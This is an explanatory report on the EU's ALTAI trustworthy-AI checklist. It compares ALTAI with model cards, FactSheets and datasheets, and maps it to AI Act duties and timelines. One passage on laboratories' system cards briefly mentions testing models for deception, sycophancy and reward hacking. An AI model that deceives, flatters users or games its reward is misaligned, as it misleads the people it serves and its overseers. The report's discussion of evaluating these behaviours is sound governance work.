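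This covers much of what EDF wants, since a bank can't avoid the requirements by replacing its online form with a chatbot. But heating controls aren't on the law's list of products, and very small firms that provide services are exempt. The reply also concerns access more than performance. The European Disability Forum's *Position Paper on EU Artificial Intelligence AI Regulation* (2021) called for disabled people to be represented in datasets, and a speech model needs such data to understand callers with dysarthria. The Act's rules on training data apply to high-risk systems, so they would not help the supplier's callers.

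## How much of the list do model cards and similar documents cover?

The company that builds the electricity supplier's telephone line probably didn't train the speech model inside it. To find out how well the model recognises dysarthric speech, or whether anyone has studied its effects on people's rights, the company would start with the model developer's published documents. These usually describe what a model is for and how well it performs. In the samples researchers have studied, they contain much less about most of ALTAI's other subjects, and hardly anything about rights assessments, the development team or accessibility.

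### Model cards, FactSheets and datasheets

A *model card* is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a format of one or two pages with nine sections, including intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as older men. One of their two sample cards is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When that model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

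A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may contain several models. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) bases IBM's format on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its own product meets a standard. The supplier answers questions about the service's purpose, performance, safety and security, and about the origin of its data and models.

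A *datasheet* explains why and how people made a dataset, what it contains, and how others should use it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet. They worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, whereas most of ALTAI's questions begin with "Did you".

All three formats are voluntary, unlike the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The table shows how closely their questions match the three subjects from the previous sections.

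| Format | Fundamental rights | People who build it | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Possible harms, who could suffer them, how likely and how large they are | Name of the developer; optionally, testing with a particular community | No question, but results by group could include disabled people |
| FactSheet | Interference with individual rights, trade-offs between rights and business interests, redress | Whether the team has a diversity of "opinions, backgrounds, and thought" | No question |
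| Datasheet | Consent, ethical review, and any study of the effects on people in the data | Who created the dataset, who collected the data and how much they earned | No question |

FactSheets come closest to ALTAI on rights and the team, but a supplier can answer the question about the team with "Proprietary". Arnold and colleagues wrote a sample FactSheet for a fictional fingerprint service. Its answer about the team is that three graduates of one college developed the service and two graduates of another university maintain it, which reveals little about their diversity. The answer about bias is much more useful. The service works less well for children and people who have done manual labour, people without fingerprints can't use it at all, and people it harms have no way to seek redress. This answer discloses a serious accessibility problem, although the format has no question on accessibility.

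### Turning ALTAI into 43 requirements

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ALTAI directly with model cards. They first collected 26 guidelines on ethics and AI. They drew 25 research papers at random from 83 suitable ones, five from each of five databases, and deliberately added ALTAI for its breadth and practical detail.

They also analysed three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards, and ten actual cards. The frameworks were model cards, FactSheets, and the University of Bristol's Explainability Fact Sheets, which concern how a system explains its results. The ten cards came from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Five were chosen at random from 22 that the earlier studies had praised, and five from the cards of the 30 models trending on the platform in early 2025.

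The researchers went through this material in three rounds, merging overlapping ideas and splitting broad ones. They ended up with 43 requirements in four groups: reliability, transparency, empowerment (which includes users' control and people's rights over their data), and beneficence (which includes fairness and effects on society and the environment). In the last round, they worded each requirement as an instruction to the person writing the documentation, usually beginning with "Explain". The table pairs four of ALTAI's questions with the closest requirements.

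| Subject of ALTAI's question | Closest requirement |
|---|---|
| How long the organisation will supply security updates | "Explain duration of safety and security coverage" |
| Whether there is a stop button or procedure | "Explain how human oversight can influence or override model predictions" |
| Whether people know they are dealing with a machine | "Explain how the user is informed about interacting with an AI" |
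| Whether a wide range of stakeholders took part | "Explain how diverse stakeholders were involved in model development" |

The new wording is more demanding, because ticking a box can't explain how stakeholders took part. It also turns a private check into a public disclosure. A company may have a well-tested stop procedure without mentioning it in a model card, so a missing explanation doesn't prove that the work wasn't done.

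### How many of the 43 do the documents cover?

Puhlfürß and colleagues recorded whether each source addressed each requirement, however briefly.

| Source | Number of documents | Requirements covered | Share of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | 1 | 34 | 79% |
| Research papers, in five groups by database | 5 per group | 23 to 29 per group | 53% to 67% |
| FactSheets framework | 1 | 24 | 56% |
| Model card framework | 1 | 20 | 47% |
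| Explainability Fact Sheets framework | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Earlier studies of model cards | 3 | 21 | 49% |
| Recommended model cards | 5 | 13 | 30% |
| Trending model cards | 5 | 11 | 26% |

The totals for groups of documents are pooled, so a requirement counts as covered if any of the five cards in a group addressed it. The paper's figures for individual requirements imply that an average recommended card covered fewer than ten of the 43 requirements, and an average trending card fewer than seven. ALTAI alone covered 34, more than any group of five research papers did together.

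The same figures show that the ten cards together addressed 15 of the 43 requirements, but only ten of those were among ALTAI's 34. The other five were the model's architecture, the training and evaluation data themselves, advice to users on reducing risks, usage permissions, and links to further documentation. A company could therefore complete ALTAI perfectly and still leave out information that an engineer wants when choosing a model.

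The ten requirements that both ALTAI and the cards cover include the quality of training and testing, the model's intended uses and its limitations. Some of the ten are barely covered. Only one card reported on an audit, only one gave contact details for the model's developers, and only one described how the developers had kept training costs down, which counted as an effort to reduce the environmental footprint.

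Many subjects were missing from all ten cards:

- how the model's predictions can be explained, and to whom;
- how people can oversee or override the model;
- how people whose data the developer used can give or withdraw consent;
- how somebody can contest a harmful result or seek redress;
- which trade-offs the developer made, such as between accuracy and fairness;
- how stakeholders took part in development.

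The cards also contained almost nothing about fairness. Several warned that the model might be biased but didn't explain how the developer had looked for bias or tried to reduce it. Such a warning is of little use to the company with the recruitment tool, which needs to know which applicants the bias could affect.

Ten cards are a very small sample, but the results are probably better than they would be for typical cards, since other researchers had praised half of them and the rest belonged to popular models. The coding also involved judgement. One researcher did most of the work in each round, and a second reviewed whether the requirements were clear and relevant. Another team would probably not get exactly 13 and 11, but it would have to disagree very often to close the gap with ALTAI's 34.

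Some of the missing subjects do appear in other cards, as the pooled total of 21 for the earlier studies shows. One of these studies found 15 cards that reported a carbon footprint, and some that encouraged users to report ethical concerns. The 2026 paper *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* summarises a similar analysis of 256 cards, in which the most common ethical themes were risks from the model's behaviour, intended uses and ways to reduce risk. The ten cards also covered most of these subjects.

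### Is ALTAI complete?

Puhlfürß and colleagues call ALTAI the "most holistic and actionable" text they analysed, but judge it incomplete because it lacks nine of their 43 requirements. They considered organising the requirements under ALTAI's headings but decided against it, partly because they consider the first heading, human agency and oversight, artificial and overlapping with others.

The method partly explains the praise, because ALTAI was one of the texts from which the researchers derived the 43 requirements. The requirement on how long safety and security coverage lasts came from ALTAI alone, so the list was certain to cover it. Requirements drawn only from the other texts would have been a harder test.

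The criticism also needs some qualification, because the nine missing requirements are not equally important. They include links to additional documentation, which the researchers say is not an ethical requirement, and a statement of which responsibilities the developer disclaims. A buyer may want both, but neither has an obvious place in a self-assessment. Leaving out advice to users on reducing risks is more serious, because an organisation that has found a risk in its own product should usually warn the people who will use it.

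The 43 requirements also differ greatly in scope, so covering 79% of them doesn't mean covering 79% of what matters. One requirement concerns all security measures against outside threats, while another concerns only the period for which the developer will maintain protection.

It also doesn't measure how much of ALTAI the 43 requirements capture. The researchers left out subjects they considered relevant only to whole systems, such as accessibility and universal design. Including those subjects would have raised ALTAI's total and probably widened the gap between ALTAI and the cards.

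### Rights, the team and accessibility among the 43

None of the 43 requirements is a fundamental rights impact assessment. Several concern particular rights, such as privacy, consent to the use of personal data, and redress, and three are about detecting bias. The closest to a general assessment is "Provide risk assessment for model usage". Six of the ten cards contained something that counted towards it, mostly a discussion of biases and performance limits, which the researchers didn't consider comprehensive. The developer of the companion robot that teaches children could meet all 43 requirements without considering the child's right to education.

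The make-up of the development team doesn't appear either, although the FactSheets framework has a question about it. The closest requirement, on involving diverse stakeholders, concerns people affected by the model's output. ALTAI's question about the team may have dropped out because the expert group made it a follow-up under accessibility and universal design, a heading that Puhlfürß and colleagues set aside as a matter for systems.

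The cards mentioned accessibility only as a benefit. The card for Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, says that developers could use it to build accessibility tools. This counted as a positive effect on society, but the electricity supplier can't learn from it whether the model recognizes the speech of callers with dysarthria.

Excluding accessibility from the requirements for model documentation goes too far, at least for models that process speech or describe images. It makes sense to treat the buttons and text boxes around a model as part of the system, but the telephone line fails these callers because of the model, and the model developer is well placed to measure that failure. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the card for a speech recognition system could compare word error rates between groups.

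### Do documents about whole systems do better?

One explanation for the gaps is that model cards describe models, while many of ALTAI's questions concern the products built around them. Earlier research partly supports this. In *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (2023), Micheli, Hupont and colleagues screened 2,237 papers for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and found 36 original approaches to documenting data or AI. Of these, 18 covered only data, four only models, and 14 both.

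Even the 14 broader approaches often covered little beyond a system's data and model. Micheli and colleagues identified the documentation of whole systems as one of the main gaps, including how users interact with a system, how they can oversee it, and the circumstances in which it operates. Many of ALTAI's questions on human agency and oversight are about these topics.

The intended readers may be part of the reason. Of the 36 approaches, 32 were for AI developers, 13 for users, and only six for people whose data a system uses or whom its results affect. A document that describes a model's architecture for developers choosing a model may not explain how a rejected job applicant can complain. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 documentation checklists and found a similar pattern, with developers making up 61% of the intended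 audiences and end users 11%.

Both reviews examined proposals, so they show what researchers thought developers should document. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined what companies had published about finished products. It covered 14 AI products for radiology, all in a medium-to-high risk class and with the CE marking that medical devices need for sale in the EU. Their uses included detecting breast cancer in mammograms and abnormalities in chest X-rays.

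The researchers tried to answer 55 questions about each product from the company's website, scientific articles and public databases. They gave one point if the information was fully available, half a point if it was partly available, and none if they couldn't find it. Vara scored highest, with 33.5 of 55 points (60.9%). The lowest score was 3.5 points (6.4%), and the median was 29.1%.

Fifteen of the questions came from ALTAI and belonged to the section on ethical considerations, where the products scored 16.6% on average and none scored more than 32.5%. Thirteen of the 14 products had some public information about human oversight. But no company had published how it monitored its product for bias, how outsiders could audit the product, or whether it had consulted an AI ethics review board, all of which ALTAI covers.

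These were complete products with a defined medical purpose, and their makers knew roughly who would use them and on whom. Their low scores therefore suggest that describing a system instead of a model is not enough to fill the gaps. Scientific publications seem to have made more difference. The ten products with open-access articles involving the company scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and the four without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%.

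The study can't show how much the companies had told regulators or hospitals in private. One researcher scored all the answers and spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website, so may have missed some information. Fehr and colleagues reply that few members of the public would search for longer. They collected the data in January 2023, and some companies may have published more since then.

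### What have newer measurements found?

Larger samples from 2025 and 2026 show a similar imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test results and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety testing and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, but often only in general terms. About 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings.

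The figure for bias is 60%, yet the ten cards contain almost nothing about fairness. The difference is probably one of definition. A warning that "this model may be biased" counts as a mention of bias, but not as an explanation of how the developer tested for it.

Even when information exists, it can be hard to find. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A company comparing ten speech models would have to read each card in full to learn whether its developer had tested the model on people with speech disabilities.

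Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, checked the documentation of 80 widely used language model projects. Coverage was high for basic model details and moderate to high for data and training. It was low for feedback, such as ways to report errors, and for broader implications, such as risks to society. Projects in healthcare and law covered broader implications better than general projects did, but still not as well as they covered technical details. No type of project did much better than the others on feedback.

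Yang and colleagues also propose a way to help developers decide what to document first. They had earlier listed 217 possible pieces of information from 240 popular projects, and they give each one a weight:

*s* = *f* / *N*

Here *f* is the number of projects that document an item, and *N* is 240. An item that 216 projects document has a weight of 0.9, and one that only 12 document has a weight of 0.05. Developers fill in the items with the highest weights first, and a section counts as sufficient once the weights of its completed items add up to a set threshold.

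Weighting information by how often projects document it saves work, but it also preserves existing gaps. If hardly any projects describe how disabled people can use a model, that information gets a tiny weight, and a developer can reach the threshold without it. Yang and colleagues state that the weights reflect common practice, not importance, but a busy team that follows the order of the weights will in effect treat the most common information as the most important.

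Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* covers machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model. For models on Hugging Face, the fields that identify the model were almost always complete, and those that draw on the model card had the largest gaps. The paper also warns that a completed field can make documentation look better than it is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that cards serve model developers better than those who later reuse, evaluate or govern the models.

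The largest companies have not clearly improved either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI developers on the information they disclose, found an average of about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the fall since 2024 may be due to changes in the index or in the companies it includes. AI21 Labs, however, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

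### What do the leading laboratories' system cards contain?

Leading AI laboratories often publish a *system card* with a new model. It is usually much longer than a model card and also covers safety tests and the protections around the model. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documents that five companies had published for their main models by late 2025.

OpenAI's document for GPT-5 covered the most extensive safety testing. The tests included attacks by several outside organisations and covered biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about the system. Its subjects included the risks of letting the model act on its own, its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It also included an assessment of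 the model's own possible welfare. Google's document for Gemini 3 covered training data, architecture, sustainability and safety.

Some of this answers ALTAI's questions on security and general safety in far more depth than an ordinary model card would. But the review doesn't mention any of the five companies' documents covering a fundamental rights impact assessment, the make-up of the development team or access for disabled people. Its descriptions are each only about a sentence long, so they could easily have missed a short passage on one of these subjects. They are good evidence of what the companies emphasised, but weaker evidence that the documents left the other subjects out entirely.

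The scale that Mamirov and colleagues use to score documentation also leaves out rights assessments, the team that built the model and accessibility. Safety evaluation and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons, together make up 45% of the score. The closest items to ALTAI's questions on rights are privacy risks, at 2%, and tests for fairness and bias, at 3%. The only item about who built the model is the organisation's name, at 1%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each scored about 80%, but a company could score 100% without publishing anything on the three missing subjects.

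## What legal weight does the list have now that the AI Act exists?

ALTAI is still voluntary, and completing it does not prove compliance with the AI Act or any other law. The Act imposes legal duties on many of the subjects ALTAI covers, mostly for high-risk systems, and companies must meet these duties in the form the Act prescribes. The company with the recruitment tool will need a technical file that authorities can inspect, whether or not it has used ALTAI.

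### The Guidelines and voluntary codes

The Act refers to the 2019 Guidelines but not to ALTAI. Recital 27, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the Guidelines' seven requirements and calls them "non-binding ethical principles". The Guidelines used "principles" only for the four ideas behind the requirements. The change of name is probably deliberate, because the Act has binding requirements of its own.

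Under the recital, developers should build the seven principles into AI models where possible, and standards bodies, among others, are encouraged to consider them. A recital explains the purpose of a law and can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it creates no duties. An authority therefore can't fine a company just for ignoring the Guidelines.

The recital also makes the principles a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Under the first paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, the AI Office and the member states are to encourage codes that apply some or all of the rules for high-risk systems to systems that are not high-risk. The company that built the electricity supplier's telephone line could adopt such a code and write a full technical file, although the law doesn't require one. The second paragraph covers all AI systems and adds further subjects, including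 elements of the Guidelines, environmental sustainability, AI literacy, and the diverse teams and accessibility discussed earlier.

ALTAI would need clear objectives and performance indicators before it could serve as a code under the second paragraph. The item on a stop button, for example, could become a target for how quickly a trained employee can shut the system down. Recital 165, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model and data cards as examples of good industry practice, so a code could also set targets for what these cards contain.

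A single company may write its own code of conduct, according to the text of Article 95 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The company can choose whether to involve civil society groups, and the article doesn't require anyone to approve the result, so the company can decide how demanding its code is. By 2 August 2028, the Commission has to evaluate how well the codes work.

### ALTAI and the technical file for high-risk systems

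Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. The documentation has to show that the system complies with the Act and be clear enough for authorities to check this. It doesn't have to be public, so a job applicant rejected by a hiring system can't normally read it.

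The table compares the file with ALTAI. The last column shows the position for high-risk systems once the rules apply.

| Subject in ALTAI | What Annex IV requires | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Foreseeable risks to rights, and of discrimination | Duty for providers to manage the risks; full impact assessment for some deployers only |
| Human agency and autonomy | No item on over-reliance or attachment | Partly a duty: supervisors must be able to stay aware of over-reliance |
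| Human oversight | Assessment of the measures needed, including help with interpreting outputs | Duty for providers and deployers |
| Security | Cybersecurity measures | Duty |
| General safety | The risk management system; foreseeable risks to health and safety | Duty |
| Accuracy | Measures used and why they suit the system; accuracy overall and for particular groups; test reports | Duty |
| Reliability and fallback plans | Measures of robustness | Duty for robustness; a backup plan is one way to meet it |
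| Privacy | No separate item | Mainly a matter for the GDPR |
| Data governance | Where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Duty |
| Traceability | No separate item on logs of the system in use | Duty: the system must record events, and deployers must keep the logs |
| Explainability and communication | Instructions for deployers; the system's abilities and limits | Duty towards deployers; more limited duties towards people affected |
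| Unfair bias | Measures of "potentially discriminatory impacts" | Duty |
| Accessibility | No item | Separate duty under Article 16(l) |
| Stakeholder participation; development team | No item | Voluntary |
| Environment | Computing resources used in development | Voluntary |
| Work and skills | No item | Voluntary, though employers must inform workers |
| Society and democracy | No item | Voluntary, except where effects on society are also risks to rights |
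| Auditability and risk management | The risk management system; a plan for monitoring the system after sale | Duty, but without an ethics review board |

In its ALTAI record, the recruitment company measured accuracy by the tool's agreement with recruiters. For Annex IV, it would also have to explain why this measure is suitable, state how accurate the tool is for particular groups of applicants, describe the test data, and have the responsible person date and sign the test report. These details would make it much easier for an inspector to notice that the tool can score well by repeating the recruiters' mistakes.

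Annex IV also requires engineering details for which ALTAI has no close equivalent, such as the hardware the system runs on, its architecture, and how the provider used or modified other companies' pre-trained components. The provider must also record its decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions. Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten model cards and found no such information in any of them.

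The recruitment company will normally assess its own compliance, much as it would with ALTAI. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. Unlike with ALTAI, an authority can later demand the company's file and can fine the company for breaking its duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

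Some high-risk systems fall outside Annex IV. Cars have their own safety legislation, so the Act would not require this file for the pedestrian-braking system that Borg and colleagues assessed. The EU plans to add corresponding requirements to the laws on such products.

### Duties for deployers

Several of ALTAI's questions became duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, because the provider can't fulfil them alone. The deployer of a high-risk system must assign trained people with the authority to supervise it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. For the recruitment tool, those people should include someone at the employer who is authorised to press the stop button.

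The AI Act's duty towards workers covers less than ALTAI does. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. ALTAI also covers whether the employer consulted them and how the system affects their skills. If a warehouse introduces software that assigns tasks according to each worker's past behaviour, the Act requires the employer to notify workers but not to consult them, although national labour law may require consultation.

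Article 27 gives some deployers the further duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights, as described earlier.

### What is still voluntary?

Stakeholder participation and the three subsections on the environment, work and society, which remained largely voluntary even for high-risk systems, contain nine of ALTAI's 69 main questions, or 13%. The real share of voluntary questions is higher, because a legal duty on a subject doesn't make every question about it compulsory. For example, providers must manage risks, but they don't have to consider setting up an ethics review board.

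The Act partly covers these subjects. Under its definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a malfunction that seriously harms the environment is a "serious incident", which providers of high-risk systems have to report. A provider doesn't have to estimate its system's environmental effects in advance, though an inspector could roughly estimate the electricity used in training from the computing resources listed in the file. Software meant to influence how people vote is high-risk, and voting is a fundamental right, so its provider has to consider that effect on democracy, but the provider of an ordinary news recommendation system usually doesn't.

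Nearly the whole list is still voluntary for most AI systems, because most are not high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes the majority as posing "limited to no risk". The electricity supplier's chatbot is probably one of these. Since August 2026, its provider has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This duty matches ALTAI's question on communication. The chatbot needs no technical file, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether its answers about bills are correct.

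The organisations behind such systems must also support AI literacy among their staff, a duty that overlaps with ALTAI's questions about training. Until July 2026, they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended this duty, so they must now take measures to support the development of literacy but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

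The same regulation makes it easier to test for bias, one of the voluntary subjects. Testing an ordinary AI system for bias may require special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. The new Article 4a allows companies to process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The electricity supplier might use this rule to study how its telephone line treats callers with dysarthria, though asking volunteers for consent would be simpler. Article 4a does not require companies to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

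### Documents for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-3.5, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 53*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has required developers of these models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.

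DATUREX's *Annex XI* lists what developers of general-purpose models must document. The general description covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence. A more detailed part covers the training process, the data, methods for detecting biases in the data, computing resources, and energy consumption. These developers must therefore document energy use, although Annex IV doesn't mention it for high-risk systems.

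A second set of information goes to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. *Recital 101*, on the European Commission's website, explains that they need to understand the model to integrate it and meet their own legal obligations. The list in SpringLex's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* begins much like Annex XI and adds practical details, such as how the model interacts with other software. It has no item for test results or energy, but Article 53 also requires the information to give these companies a good understanding of the model's abilities and limits, which would be difficult without any test results.

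The AI Office's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, combines the two annexes in a Model Documentation Form. Developers who sign the transparency chapter commit to filling in the form. It marks which information is for the AI Office, which is for national authorities, and which is for companies building on the model. The form lets developers keep one document instead of two overlapping ones, but much of what they write never reaches those companies or the public.

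These documents answer ALTAI's questions about data and energy, and some of those about accuracy and bias. They have no specific items on several of its other subjects:

- whether disabled people can use the model;
- whether people affected by it took part in its development, or who was on the team;
- how somebody can challenge a harmful result;
- how it changes people's work.

Some of these questions depend on the product a company puts the model in, but the one about the development team doesn't. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. This duty is closer to ALTAI's questions about rights and democracy, but it concerns harm on a much larger scale than one unfair rejection by a recruitment tool.

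The rules also leave out many models. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), the duty to keep technical documentation doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public parameters, unless they pose systemic risks. A model that only transcribes speech probably isn't general-purpose, so if the electricity supplier's telephone line uses one, the Act may not require anyone to document how well it recognises callers with dysarthria.

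For high-risk systems, an additional rule covers other models too. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a model for it must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. If the recruitment company buys a model that extracts skills from CVs, it can use this agreement to obtain error rates for different groups of applicants. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

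### The timetable as of December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for systems in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

| Date | What applies |
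|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy; the first eight bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and public benefits |
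| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The technical file in Annex IV is therefore not yet compulsory for anyone. Even after December 2027, systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the recruitment company starts selling a version in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new private employers without writing the file. It is less clear how long the exemption would last for a tool retrained every few months. Systems intended for public authorities, such as one made for the city council, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

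A main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one whose reference is in the Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but completing ALTAI does not create this presumption.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes slow progress on the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends following the Code of Practice instead, but doing so doesn't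 create a presumption of compliance.

The new dates don't depend on the standards, so the duties will begin even if the standards are delayed again. A provider without a standard to follow has to describe in its file how it met each requirement. Good records from an ALTAI assessment could help, because the reports and test results behind the answers can go into the file. The web tool's scores would be of little use.

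The Digital Omnibus also simplifies the paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and for small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. The Commission must create a shorter form for the information in Annex IV, and the outside bodies that assess some systems must accept it. The form may help the recruitment company, but it won't reduce the testing the company has to do.

### Who still uses ALTAI?

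The list's clearest remaining use is in research, partly because the AI Act exempts much of it. The Act doesn't cover AI developed and used only for scientific research. It also doesn't cover research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A university team may therefore have no duties under the Act while it builds an experimental system, but still have to satisfy an ethics review to get funding.

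The Commission's 2021 guidance on ethics self-assessment for EU grants refers applicants with AI projects to ALTAI. Prégent and Grinbaum's course trains research ethics reviewers in the seven requirements. Applicants who rely on the list alone could miss risks to fundamental rights that a reviewer following Mantelero's broader advice would notice.

The Commission doesn't appear to have revised or replaced ALTAI since July 2020, and neither the AI Act nor the Digital Omnibus requires it to. The Commission's current voluntary initiative for companies is the AI Pact, which invites developers and deployers to comply with the Act's main duties.

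Organisations can still make ALTAI binding by contract. If the city council's contract for the recruitment tool requires a completed ALTAI with evidence for each answer, the company has to supply one, and the council can enforce the contract if the company doesn't. The council would need to specify which items it wants answered, because the list lets the company leave out any it considers irrelevant.

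## Which items can developers realistically answer?

If the city council writes ALTAI into its contract for the recruitment tool, the software company may be unable to answer some items, because it doesn't know how the council's recruiters will use the ranking and may have bought the model inside the tool from another firm. Researchers who have studied or tried the list disagree about what a supplier should do then. Some think it can leave out items that depend on the finished product. Others want suppliers to record whatever they know, because their customers often can't find it out. Some people also suspect that developers could answer more of the list if they thought it mattered, and some critics doubt that developers should assess their own work at all.

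### Items that depend on the finished product

Borg and colleagues, who assessed the pedestrian-braking system, make the most detailed case for leaving items out. The system, SMIRK, is a real open-source prototype, but they invented a company that supplies it to a carmaker. They planned four versions, from a minimal one trained only on synthetic images to one that retrains itself overnight in every car. They decided which of ALTAI's questions apply to driver-assistance systems in general, and then what the company should do about the rest.

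They judged 18 of the 69 main questions not applicable. These are all four on accessibility, all eight on society and the environment, three on how people interact with the system, two on communication and one on redress. Their main reason is that the driver interacts with the car rather than directly with the braking system. A modern car may have dozens of assistance systems, and drivers can't attend to separate messages from each. The carmaker therefore designs the dashboard, and only the carmaker can check whether a deaf driver notices a warning.

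The supplier still has a lot to provide. SMIRK sends the car the signal needed for the dashboard light mentioned earlier. The supplier would also tell the carmaker how often the system brakes unnecessarily and how often it misses a pedestrian, keep the logs needed to explain a particular decision, and supply security updates. The carmaker would forward complaints about privacy or bias to the supplier.

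This division makes sense for the dashboard, but Borg and colleagues apply it too widely. They reasonably argue that one supplier can't say much about how self-driving vehicles affect truck drivers' jobs. But two of the eight questions they set aside concern the environment, and a supplier could measure the electricity its system uses when it retrains itself in every car overnight. They are more careful about disability. They leave accessibility to the carmaker, but they would still consult wheelchair users and older people about the training data, because the system has to recognise them as pedestrians.

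Because the company is fictional, most of its answers describe plans. The trial shows which questions make sense for a supplier, but not whether a real supplier with a deadline would have the evidence to answer them.

*Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) describes the use of ALTAI in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU research project with more than 500 participants and a budget of over €400 million. In January 2021, an ethics review asked the project to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and Leach, who worked on the project's ethics, turned ALTAI into an online survey and sent it to every part of the project.

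The analysis covered 115 survey responses. Forty respondents used or developed AI, and 14 of those described their AI as significant, meaning it was designed to interact with people in a way that could affect individuals or society. Only those 14 answered the remaining questions. Eight thought low accuracy could do harm, six thought their system could affect people's work, and three thought it could harm society or democracy.

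When asked what they had done about a risk, several survey respondents replied that it was "application-specific". Three said they had not designed their system for people with a range of abilities, and one explained that theirs was "too far from an end-product to worry about these aspects".

Stahl and Leach accept part of this defence, since nobody can accurately predict the uses of a technology while it is still in research. They warn that a team may then either try to consider every possible consequence, which is an endless task, or ignore them all because they are uncertain. ALTAI gives little guidance on how likely a consequence must be before a team should act on it.

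But the researchers were more willing to make some predictions than others. When asked about work, they described robots that would take over heavy or dull factory tasks, although nobody was using the robots there yet. If they could foresee that benefit, they could also foresee the robots replacing workers. Another respondent had already planned a way to shut down a robot arm that was not yet in use. And 13 of the 14 said they had kept records of how they developed the system, where the training data came from and the system's possible effects, which they could do without knowing what the final product would be.

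Stahl and Leach acknowledge that fourteen people from one project can't represent AI research in general. They also changed some of ALTAI's wording and surveyed individuals, whereas the list recommends a mixed team. Surveying individuals probably made "application-specific" a more common answer, because an engineer who doesn't know how a hospital would use a brain model might learn it from a doctor on the same team. Respondents also decided for themselves whether their AI was significant, and 26 people who worked with AI left the survey because they judged that theirs wasn't.

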